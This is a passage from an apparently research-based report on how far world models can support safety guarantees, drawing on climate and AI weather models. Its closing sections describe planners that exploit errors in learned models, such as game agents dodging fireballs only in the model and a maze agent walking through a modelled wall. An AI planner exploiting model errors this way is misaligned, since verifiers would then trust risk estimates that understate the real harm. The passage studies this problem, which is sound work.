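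Most of the rise in average sensitivity came from feedbacks, mainly from low clouds outside the tropics, which thinned and shrank more as the new models warmed. One likely reason is that modellers adjusted the mixture of ice and liquid droplets in clouds below freezing to match observations better. As these clouds warm, some of the ice gives way to liquid, which reflects more sunlight and so limits the warming. A model that starts with too much ice exaggerates this effect, so correcting the mixture weakened the effect and raised the sensitivity. The overall effect of clouds in CMIP6 ranged from slightly reducing the warming to strongly increasing it, according to *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020).

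*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) notes that the CMIP6 models also match the observed climate better than their predecessors on most large-scale measures. Yet they disagree more about the future. In *Climate simulations*, Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) expect models to converge as they become more realistic, but say that in the meantime it is often impossible to predict how a single improvement will affect a model's climate sensitivity.

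Before its sixth assessment, the IPCC had mostly treated every model as an equally good estimate, a practice known as "model democracy". For the sixth, it used other evidence, including measurements of recent warming, traces of ancient climates and studies of individual processes, to judge that the sensitivity was likely between 2.5 and 4°C. Many of the hottest models had also simulated past temperatures poorly. The IPCC therefore weighted the models by how well they matched observed warming, and combined the result with a simpler model based on its own estimate of sensitivity. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a guest article on the same group's proposal, reports that the IPCC's projections of further warming by 2100 were 15 to 29% lower than the plain average of the models.

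The group wanted other researchers to do something similar. They could drop models whose response was outside the likely range, which would exclude about 40% of them. Or they could ask what happens when the world is, for example, 2°C warmer, rather than in 2100. Every model can help answer that, because a hot model reaches 2°C earlier. The group would still use the hot models to study unlikely but severe outcomes. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected in a reply in the same journal, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*.

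Severe outcomes matter most for a safety guarantee. A verifier who has to keep the chance of disaster below one in a thousand can't drop a model that has a 5% chance of being right, though a forecaster who wants the best estimate can.

### CMIP7 and finer grids

More recent evidence counts against models with low climate sensitivity. The Earth absorbs more energy than it gives off, and satellites show that the gap grew between 2001 and 2023. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that these models fail to reproduce the trend. The record is short, and natural variation may explain part of the trend. Even so, a model can reproduce past temperatures well but the energy balance poorly, so the choice of test affects which models the assessors trust.

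The seventh phase, CMIP7, is now under way. In *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expected more than 30 centres to contribute and most of the priority data to be published by the end of 2026. Researchers discussed early results in November at *All things CMIP7* (2026), a seminar held by EERIE, a European modelling project. It is too early to tell whether the range of climate sensitivity has narrowed. In *Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases*, a review of earlier phases, Brown, Bischof and colleagues (2026) found that many errors have survived several generations of models despite finer grids and better formulas, which gives some reason for caution.

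Some of the disagreement between climate models comes from physics that scientists understand well. The immediate effect of extra carbon dioxide on radiation should be nearly the same in every model. But in a talk reported by CMIP (2026), Shiv Priyam Raghuraman said differences in this effect account for about half of the models' disagreement over the effective heating from the gas. Models use simplified radiation formulas because the full calculation takes too long.

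A finer grid removes the need for some formulas. With cells a few kilometres wide, a model can simulate large thunderstorms directly. Halving the width of the cells takes about eight times as much computing, because it gives four times as many columns of air and usually requires time steps half as long. Going from 100 km to 1 km therefore takes about a million times as much.

In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 1.25 km cells on one of the world's largest supercomputers and simulated about 146 days per day of computing. At that speed, the 150-year run used to estimate climate sensitivity would take just over a year. Tuning usually takes many runs. Even at this resolution, the model would still need formulas for droplets, turbulence and the small, low clouds that caused much of the trouble in CMIP6.

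### Why agreement can mislead

Agreement among many models is good evidence that they are right only if their errors are independent. Suppose 27 models each have a typical error of 1°C. If the errors are independent, the average of the models has a typical error of 0.19°C. If half of the variance in each model's error comes from mistakes that all of them share, the typical error of the average is 0.72°C, about the same as for two independent models. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help. The shared mistakes also don't show up in the spread among the models.

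Climate models share mistakes. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, compared the temperature and rainfall patterns of an earlier generation of models and grouped similar ones into a family tree. Models from the same centre were usually close together, as were models from different centres that used the same atmospheric code. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found that the next generation of models also resembled its predecessors. Sharing code is sensible because writing a model from scratch takes years. The Norwegian model NorESM, for example, builds on an American one. Hourdin and colleagues show that four model versions from three centres use the same formula for how fast ice crystals fall, each with its own scaling factor.

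Models that share no code can still have the same errors, because their developers read the same papers and tune to the same satellite data. For decades, many models have simulated two bands of heavy rain across the tropical Pacific, one on each side of the equator, although the real southern band is much weaker.

Zelinka and colleagues partly allowed for related models by averaging the models from each centre before testing for significance, which reduced 27 models to 19 results. They acknowledged that models from different centres may also be related. Hourdin and colleagues warn that if modellers all tuned to the same targets, or kept fewer models, the results would agree better, but this would hide the uncertainty without reducing it.

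### Adding randomness

A formula for the average effect of clouds works best when a grid cell contains many of them. If thunderstorms form independently, the actual number in a cell typically differs from the average by about 5% when the average is 400, and by about 50% when it is 4. An ordinary parameterization leaves out this variation because it always gives the same answer for the same humidity and temperature.

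*Stochastic parameterization* adds random terms to restore the variation that formulas for unresolved processes leave out. In *Stochastic representation of model uncertainties in the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, Buizza, Miller and Palmer (1999) multiplied the combined effect of these formulas by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, which stayed the same over a region for several hours at a time. Each run in the ensemble used different numbers. This made the runs spread out more and improved the probabilities that forecasters calculated from them, especially for rain.

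Adding randomness to a model can also correct errors in its averages. Suppose rain starts when moisture exceeds 10, and a grid cell's average moisture is 8. A formula that uses only the average predicts no rain. But if moisture varies evenly between 4 and 12, it rains a quarter of the time.

The method has limits that matter for a guarantee. Multiplying zero by a random number gives zero, so the random factors won't create a process that the formulas leave out. In the tank model, random changes to the valve's speed would produce a range of peak levels, but none would account for the gutter. Forecasters can check the size of the random factors against the weather every day, but for a climate-like task they have to assume that the right size stays the same as conditions change.

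### Learning the formula from data

The other approach is to replace the formulas with a neural network. Researchers run a detailed model that simulates clouds more directly, average its output over large grid cells, and train the network to predict how small-scale motions affect each cell. They then put the network into a coarse model.

A neural network can do very well on test data and still fail when it runs inside a climate model. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-Graining*, found that their model became unstable within days. Storms carry moisture to high altitudes, so moist air there accompanies heavy rain. The network used this moisture to predict rain, although the moisture is mostly an effect of the storms. This did no harm on the test data, but in the running model the network's errors changed the upper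 air, which changed its next prediction, and the errors grew. Removing the upper-air inputs made the model stable.

Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) had more success in *Deep learning to represent subgrid processes in climate models*. Their network ran stably for several simulated years on an imaginary planet covered by ocean, and was about 20 times faster than the detailed model it replaced. But a network trained only on the original climate failed when they warmed the ocean by 4°C. A network trained on both climates also worked at temperatures in between.

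Researchers have since made progress on both problems:

- Yuval and O'Gorman (2020) used a random forest, a method whose predictions are averages of examples in the training data. Its output therefore can't go far outside what the detailed model produced, and it obeys conservation of energy if the examples do. Their model was stable at several grid sizes.
- Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2024), in *Climate-invariant machine learning*, changed the inputs. Air that is 4°C warmer can hold about 30% more water vapour, so a network that takes the amount of vapour as input will see values it never met in training. Relative humidity changes much less. With inputs of this kind, networks trained in one climate made much better predictions in a warmer one.
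- Hu and colleagues (2025) kept a network stable for five simulated years in a model with realistic continents, partly by building in limits on the temperatures at which clouds can contain liquid or ice.

In *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024) trained the learned part of their model, NeuralGCM, together with the equations for air flow, using records of real weather. NeuralGCM forecast the weather about as well as the best conventional models and could simulate decades of climate when given sea temperatures. Some long runs still became unstable, and the model did not extrapolate to a substantially warmer climate.

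Most of these improvements came from adding knowledge that the training data did not supply, such as which variables are causes and which quantities stay comparable as the climate warms.

### People as the unresolved process

A world model for an AI system that works among people can't simulate human decisions directly, just as a climate model can't simulate clouds directly. The developers of a self-driving car, for example, use a formula for how often pedestrians step into the road and how they react. They fit its parameters to past behaviour, and errors in the parameters can cancel out. Suppose that in the model 1% of pedestrians step out in front of the car and 10% of those fail to jump back, when the real figures are 2% and 5%. Both give one collision per thousand pedestrians. If the developers then introduce a car so quiet that nobody jumps back, the model predicts 10 collisions per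 thousand, but the real number is 20.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help write world models, and the warning about agreement applies to those models too. If a developer asked several systems for a world model and trusted whatever the results had in common, the shared parts might still be wrong, because language models learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

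In other respects climate modellers have an easier task than people who model human behaviour, because conservation laws hold in any climate and restrict even a badly fitted formula. A cloud formula can move water and heat around, but it must not create them. The rain that falls from a column of air has to equal the water that enters it, minus whatever leaves in other ways or stays in the air. Human behaviour has a few similar limits. Nobody can run at 15 metres per second, and every payment one person makes is a payment someone else receives. A verifier can use such limits, but they don't determine how many people will obey an evacuation order or how a bank will respond to a rumour.

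Cloud modellers can run a more detailed simulation to find out what their formula should give in a warmer world, because the physics of a droplet will be the same there. Social scientists have no such detailed model of a person. People also change their habits when the rules change, so relationships fitted under one economic policy may not hold under another, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976. A verifier could allow for a range of possible behaviour instead of relying on a single formula, but this makes the guarantee weaker.

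Frequent observation can partly make up for a lack of physical laws to constrain a model. A city's pedestrians cross its roads many thousands of times a day, so the developers of the quiet car could soon correct their figures. Nobody can collect comparable data on how a country's institutions respond to an AI system far more capable than any before it. Climate models have both conservation laws and decades of satellite data to constrain them, yet the highest climate sensitivity among the CMIP6 models was three times the lowest. A world model that includes institutions has much less to constrain it.

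## Do models hold up in conditions they were not fitted to?

A world model may fit everything its developers have observed and still fail in new conditions, as the delivery robot's model did in the warehouse shortcut. Weather forecasters can test for this because the weather breaks local records somewhere on Earth almost every day.

AI weather models make this question pressing. Developers train a neural network on about 40 years of global weather maps, usually from ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which combines past observations with a weather model to fill the gaps between them. The network predicts the map 6 to 24 hours after the current one, then uses that prediction as input to forecast further ahead. A physics-based model, by contrast, uses the same equations even when the temperature passes the highest on record.

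AI weather models are usually compared with forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a physics-based model called the IFS. Its HRES forecast is a single detailed run of the IFS, and its IFS ensemble consists of 50 runs. AI models now do better on most average scores. For example, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures. But record-breaking weather is so rare that it hardly affects these averages.

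### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested an AI weather model on storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained the model, FourCastNet, after removing every weather map that contained a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 or above, on a scale where 5 is the strongest. They then tested it on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023. Removing the strong storms had cut the training data by a quarter, so for comparison they trained another version with a quarter of the maps removed at random but all the strong storms kept.

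The lower the air pressure at a storm's centre, the stronger the storm. In ERA5, a Category 5 storm has a pressure below about 970 hectopascals (hPa), and the reduced training data contained nothing in the tropics below 988 hPa. The version trained on these data barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When a storm was already below 988 hPa at the start of the forecast, this version predicted that it would weaken, but the real storms kept strengthening. The comparison version forecast the same storms fairly well.

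This failure did not show up in the average scores. The version trained without strong storms predicted global weather about as accurately as the others. It also predicted the storms' paths about as well, because the surrounding winds that steer a storm are not unusual. But it forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean at a time. The resulting models could still forecast Category 5 storms in that ocean with some skill, so they had learned something useful from tropical storms in other oceans. The training data also included many winter storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, such as 960 hPa, but these did not help. Winter storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical storms get theirs from condensing moisture.

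Weather that breaks no records can also be unfamiliar to a model. Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, predicted the paths of tropical storms from 2020–2024 better overall than physics-based models did. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that it did worse than those models on the few storms that turned abruptly.

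### The rain in Dubai

In April 2024, about 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm, although the most in their training data for that area was 33 mm. They seemed to have predicted an event more extreme than those they were trained on, which FourCastNet could not do.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) distinguish two explanations in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. A model *extrapolates* if it learns from weaker storms in the same place how a stronger one would behave. It *translocates* if it reuses what it learned from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere. The training data contained many such storms in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

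To find out which explanation was right, they trained GraphCast further on altered data. They left Dubai's rainfall unchanged but capped rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm in 12 hours. If GraphCast had been extrapolating from local storms, its rainfall forecast should hardly have changed. Instead it dropped to just over 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressure correctly.

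This shows that the forecast depended on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the altered data, besides leaving out strong storms, trained the network to cap storms of this kind at 30 mm. Sun and colleagues accept that the models may extrapolate a little. They also looked at five of the heaviest rainstorms of 2020–2023, each with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm for them, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm.

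Part of this shortfall comes from smoothing. If a model can't predict exactly where a band of heavy rain will fall, spreading the rain thinly over a wide area reduces its average error. FuXi, an AI model from Shanghai, forecast less than 33 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, when the location was clearer.

### The records of 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three existing AI models on a much larger set of events. They took the ERA5 extremes from 1979 to 2017 for each point on the map and each calendar month, then looked for later weather that exceeded them. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. One heatwave can set records at many points, so these aren't all separate events.

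Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but on record-breaking events HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, especially when a record was broken by a wide margin. They also tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they shared training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

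One of them, Erich Fischer, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly, in an interview for Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher not involved in the study, pointed out that the three models belonged to an older generation. Each gives a single forecast, while newer AI models produce ensembles.

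### Why a good forecast can look bad on extreme days

Developers train most single-forecast models to minimize average squared error, which the models do best by forecasting the average of all the outcomes that could follow from today's weather. Suppose that a town's temperature in three days could be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C, each equally likely, and that the local record is 41°C. The best single forecast by this measure is 40°C, which is below the record even though the chance of breaking it is 40%.

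| Days included in the test | Average actual temperature | Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 40°C | 40°C | 0 |
| Days above 41°C | 43°C | 40°C | −3°C |
| Days above 43°C | 44°C | 40°C | −4°C |

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues), both from October 2026, object to the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues. They argue that the forecast is as good as a single number can be, even though it seems to have a ceiling and its error grows with the margin by which the record is broken. Statisticians call the general problem the *forecaster's dilemma*. If people judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened, the best strategy is to predict disaster every day. Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and ran a second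 test on the cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

The objection explains why the AI models' underestimates grew, but not why HRES beat them. If HRES had forecast one of the five temperatures at random, its typical error on record days would have been 4.2°C, compared with 3.2°C for their average, so it must have had some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that during heat records in 2022, HRES was warmer than the average of the IFS ensemble more than 80% of the time. A run that was no better or warmer than the others would have been above the average about half the time. HRES may contain better information about such days, or it may just run warmer.

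### Forecasting the chance of a record

An ensemble avoids the problem because it gives a probability. In the example, two of the five possible temperatures break the record, so an ensemble should put the chance at 40%. Forecasters can test these probabilities on every day with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the temperature breaks the record and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always predicts a record scores a perfect 0 on record days but the worst possible score, 1, on all other days.

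Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the IFS ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. The table shows how many records were hotter than any run in the ensemble predicted, and the ratio of records that occurred to the number expected from the forecast probabilities.

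| Ensemble | Records hotter than every run | Actual records per record implied |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The right-hand column matters most for a safety specification that limits the probability of harm. Someone who used the IFS ensemble to limit the chance of record heat would have seen about 50% more records than expected. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were nearly right overall, even though each of these records exceeded the local maximum for 1979–2017.

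The second row shows that many of the physics-based model's misses had little to do with unfamiliar weather. The IFS runs were too similar to one another, and actual temperatures often exceeded all of their forecasts even on ordinary days. With a simple correction, which ECMWF's users can fit to past errors, the forecasts caught most of the missed records but predicted records too often.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on record heat, cold and wind, using a score that counts both the probability of a record and its size. Two days ahead, they beat the IFS by 18–34% on heat records and 34–41% on cold records. Three of them beat it by 16–19% on wind, but the fourth, a small version of Google's GenCast, did 29% worse. All these advantages shrank at longer range, to 2–10% for heat at ten days.

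They also raised the threshold beyond the old record, in steps scaled to how much each place's extremes usually vary from year to year. At the highest threshold, the AI ensembles' advantage in forecasting heat two days ahead grew to 55–62%. Most of that gain came from days when no such heat occurred, so it is not clear evidence of successful extrapolation. The IFS predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI ensembles could gain by raising fewer false alarms. On the only 28 observations that passed the threshold, WeatherNext 2's forecasts scored 18% worse than the IFS's, though testing on those cases alone favours a model that predicts extremes too often.

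The evidence is stronger for cold, where WeatherNext 2's error was about half that of the IFS across 203 observations beyond the highest threshold. For wind, two of the three better AI ensembles lost their advantage at the highest threshold in forecasts ten days ahead.

Avoiding false alarms saves money and keeps people's trust in warnings. But a guarantee against disaster depends on how well the model predicts the cases where disaster happens, and a model can improve its overall score without improving on those cases.

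### Checking against the wrong temperature

Each of these tests needs a record of the actual weather. Thermometers don't cover the whole globe, so researchers use either ERA5 or the maps from which HRES starts its forecasts. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES maps, counting each point and time separately. Only 317,268 appeared in both. The two sources differ most over mountains and along coasts. A model trained on one source also reproduces that source's errors.

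The choice of reference data can reverse a ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues reexamined single forecasts for 2020 from the models that Zhang and colleagues had tested. On heat and cold records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when the forecasts were compared with ERA5 temperatures, but HRES had the smallest errors when the same forecasts were compared with the HRES maps. For the strength of record winds, HRES did better with either source.

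The AI ensembles benefit from the same effect. Google had adjusted WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen to the HRES maps, and their large advantage in the table is measured against those maps. Their advantage was smaller against ERA5, and the IFS ensemble did better at some forecast ranges. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 still had better Brier scores for records, by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. But about half the station records were hotter than every run of either AI ensemble, and 62–63% were hotter than every IFS run.

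Developers who train and test a world model on output from the same simulator also risk missing errors that the model and the simulator share. To find those errors, they need measurements from a separate source, such as a camera in the real warehouse.

### Tropical storms again

AI ensembles predict a tropical storm's path better than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) predicted the locations of about 90% of 41 storms from 2025 more accurately than the IFS ensemble did. But it underestimated the strongest winds, and the IFS came closer.

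The weakness comes at least partly from the training data, because ERA5 understates the winds in these storms. Developers of the more specialized WeatherNext Cyclones added a database of observed storms to its training data. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the system predicts intensity better than models built for that purpose, and forecasters have used it live since June 2025. So AI models can forecast very strong winds if their training data contain them. This doesn't show how well they would forecast a storm stronger than any in the database.

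Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 papers and still favour physics-based models for record-breaking events. However, they excluded work that had not yet passed peer review, and almost all the studies of records they covered tested models that produce a single forecast rather than an ensemble. For heat, newer results outweigh their verdict, because AI ensembles now predict the chance of a local record a few days ahead better than the leading physics-based ensemble does. The evidence for wind is mixed.

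None of the October tests repeats the experiment with the missing storms. A temperature that is new for London in July may be common in Madrid, so a model can often apply what it learned from one place to another (translocation). It is still unknown how the new ensembles would handle weather with no counterpart anywhere in their training data.

### Can a model be right for the wrong reasons?

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a model has captured how the atmosphere works and will keep working in new conditions just because it forecasts well.

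In the real atmosphere, small differences between two starting states grow faster the smaller they are, because they begin in tiny, quickly changing eddies. More precise measurements therefore extend forecasts by less and less. Physics-based models reproduce this strong form of the butterfly effect, but in the usual AI models, small differences grow at the same steady rate whatever their size.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Physics-based models can't do this in practice because friction and mixing destroy information, and small errors grow rapidly when the equations are reversed. Yet a network trained on ERA5 could reconstruct past weather with useful accuracy up to 6.5 days back, while the same design running forwards was useful up to 9.1 days ahead.

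They traced both oddities to gaps in the training data. ERA5 leaves out small eddies, and most AI models use only one snapshot of it every few hours. To test this explanation, they trained 12 networks of identical design on different portions of the data from a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, for which they had complete data. Networks trained on only the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast those variables well, but had no butterfly effect and could run backwards. Networks trained on all the data behaved much more like the true equations, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

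This happens because a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the fast processes without simulating them, so it avoids the rapid error growth they cause. The published versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar pattern. The version that moves ahead 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves ahead one hour at a time does so for only 2 days, but its error growth is closer to the real atmosphere's. The two are not directly comparable, because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps and adds its own error at each one. In the toy atmosphere, however, networks without the fast variables lacked the butterfly effect even when they took the shortest steps.

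So accurate forecasts don't show that a model has the right dynamics, and in these experiments the more faithful models forecast less well. Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. If nearby states move apart too slowly in the model, the bound on accumulated error from Asadi and colleagues still holds, as long as the engineer has bounded the model's one-step error against the real system. But if a verifier makes tiny changes to the model's starting state and takes the spread of the results as the range of possible futures, that range will be too narrow.

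### Good forecasts, wrong frequencies

A model that does well at one task may not do well at another, even when both concern the same weather. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model on 100 simulated years from PlaSim, a simple climate model. PlaSim requires so little computing power that they could also simulate 50,000 summers with it and count how often heatwaves of each severity occurred. They then tried to reproduce these frequencies with the AI model.

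The AI model got the frequency of heatwaves wrong, even for those that occur about once a decade. It gave the right frequency for heatwaves in France that occur about once in 2,000 years, but only because the curve of its estimates happened to cross the true curve there. An engineer who had checked only that value would have wrongly trusted the model's other estimates.

The same AI model was very useful in a smaller role. Lancelin and colleagues ran 400 PlaSim simulations side by side and regularly used the AI model to predict which were heading for a heatwave. They copied the promising ones, stopped some of the others, and adjusted the probabilities to account for this selection. The results matched those from the full set of 50,000 summers with roughly a hundredth of the computation. Poor forecasts would have slowed the search without biasing the results, because PlaSim produced all the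 weather. A verifier could likewise use a fast learned model to look for failures and a more trustworthy one to calculate their probability.

### Fifty years of warming projections

Climate models have a long record of being tested in conditions that nobody had observed when the models were built. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures later observed. Ten agreed with the observed warming. Several of the others had responded correctly to greenhouse gases but assumed the wrong emissions. When the comparison accounted for this, 14 of the 17 agreed.

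This is an out-of-sample test, and the earliest projections are the most impressive. In 1970 the Earth had not warmed for about three decades, so modellers had no recent warming to tune to. They relied on the physics of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, which works the same way at concentrations no one has yet measured in the air.

But the test covers only a fairly steady rise in one number, the average temperature of the whole planet. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model Trends with Observations*, reviewed how well models reproduce other changes and found less consistent results. Since about 1980, the surface of the eastern tropical Pacific has warmed little or even cooled, while most models simulate clear warming there. In the models, the air over dry regions also became moister as the world warmed, but observations show little such change.

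Cool water in the eastern Pacific favours low clouds, which slow global warming. If the difference comes from a natural fluctuation, it will fade, and warming may speed up. If it comes from an error in the models, their projections of rainfall and drought in many countries may be wrong. Scientists don't yet agree on how much each contributes. Either way, a model's good record on global temperature is little reason to trust its rainfall projections for a particular country.

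AI climate models have a much shorter record. Hassanzadeh and colleagues count *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), a systematic evaluation, among the promising early results. But they worry that training these models on coarse data, sometimes daily averages, may leave out physics that matters more for a changing climate than for next week's weather. In simple test systems, learned models that lacked some of the variables responded wrongly when the conditions driving the system changed.

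### What a good test record supports

A test record supports claims about the quantity tested, in conditions like those of the test. WeatherNext 2's record supports relying on its probabilities of local record heat over land up to five days ahead, but not relying as heavily on its peak winds in a tropical storm. An AI model's skill at daily forecasts is also weak evidence of how often it would produce a once-in-a-century heatwave.

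To rely on a model beyond its tested conditions, developers need a reason to think that the same processes will still be at work. The situation may have occurred elsewhere, as with the Dubai storm, or a physical law may cover both the old conditions and the new ones, which is why projections from the 1970s could succeed. Without either reason, a model may fail even slightly outside its tested range. Suppose that engineers have tested a model of a power grid in winters down to −15°C, but gas pipelines begin to freeze at −17°C. Only two degrees outside the tested range, the model lacks a process that determines whether the power stays on.

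Developers can also measure how quickly a model gets worse outside its data by setting aside the most extreme cases, fitting the model to the rest and checking its errors on those cases, as in the experiment with the missing storms. If the errors are large, as they were for FourCastNet, the developers have no basis for a guarantee beyond their data. If the errors are small, they have some evidence that the model would also be accurate on cases slightly more extreme than any in the full data set. They would still be assuming that nothing new happens between the data and those more extreme cases, which would be false in the grid example.

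## What changes when an AI system chooses its actions using the model?

Weather does not depend on the model used to forecast it, so forecasters can expect the model's errors tomorrow to resemble its errors on similar days in the past. An AI system that plans with a world model, however, uses the model to compare many possible plans and carries out the one with the best predicted result. This tends to favour plans whose results the model overestimates, so the chosen plan may not be the best one available. *Towards Safe World Models* identifies this tendency, along with accumulating error, as a way that inaccurate predictions lead to unsafe actions.

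### The safest-looking of 100 plans

Suppose a planner has 100 plans, each with a true 5% risk of harm. The model's risk estimates are right on average, with independent errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within *s* of the truth. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) puts the lowest of 100 such estimates about 2.5*s* below the true risk on average. If *s* is one percentage point, the chosen plan's estimated risk averages about 2.5%, half its true risk.

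Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The average gap grows with the number of plans, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56*s* for two plans, 1.54*s* for ten and about 4.9*s* for a million.

Suppose the safety specification limits the risk to 3%, so that none of the 100 plans is acceptable. Each plan has a 2.3% chance of receiving a risk estimate low enough to pass. But there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 passes, and the planner will submit that one.

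The effect holds even if the plans differ in risk or the errors don't follow a bell curve. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, which works for risks as follows. The chosen plan's estimated risk is no higher than that of the truly safest plan. On average, the safest plan's estimated risk equals its true risk, which is no higher than the chosen plan's true risk. So on average the chosen plan looks at least as safe as it is.

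The gap is smaller when one plan is clearly better than the rest. For three equally good plans it is 0.85*s*. If their true values are *s* apart, it is 0.54*s*, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original paper gave 0.22*s*. Errors that all the plans share don't add to the gap. If an unnoticed gutter makes every plan for the water tank look safer by the same amount, all the estimates are wrong, but picking the lowest one doesn't add to the error.

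The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. In the example, the planner loses nothing by its choice because all the plans are equally risky. That might be good enough for a business, but not for a verifier, since the estimate is all it produces.

The planner can also choose a worse plan if the model is more accurate about some plans than others. Suppose 50 plans have a true risk of 5%, which the model estimates with an *s* of 0.1 points, and another 50 have a true risk of 6%, which it estimates with an *s* of 1 point. The lowest estimate averages about 4.8% in the first group and 3.75% in the second, so the planner will almost always choose a plan from the second group, even though those plans are riskier.

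Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation of what such plans are usually like. Someone who knew that plans for this task generally carry a risk of about 5% would hardly lower that figure because of one estimate of 2.5%. Ben-Haim objects that the prior has to come from somewhere. Another option is to check the chosen plan with a second model whose errors are independent of the first model's. The second estimate will average 5%, so the plan will usually fail the check. But if the planner can keep submitting plans until one passes, it will need only about 44 attempts on average, and the search will then exploit the second model's errors too.

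### Agents that exploit learned models

Researchers have seen this in practice. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a video game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting, but they didn't work in the real game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the phrase *model exploitation* to their work and to a 2019 paper by Michael Janner and colleagues. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates the problem with a maze in which the goal is seven steps away, but only three in the learned model, because there the agent can pass through a wall.

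*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if, for some pair of controllers, one scores higher in the model and the other scores higher in the world. It proves that if developers can adjust a controller continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all controllers exactly as the world does or gives them all the same score. This is because a small change to some controller raises its score in the model and lowers it in the world.

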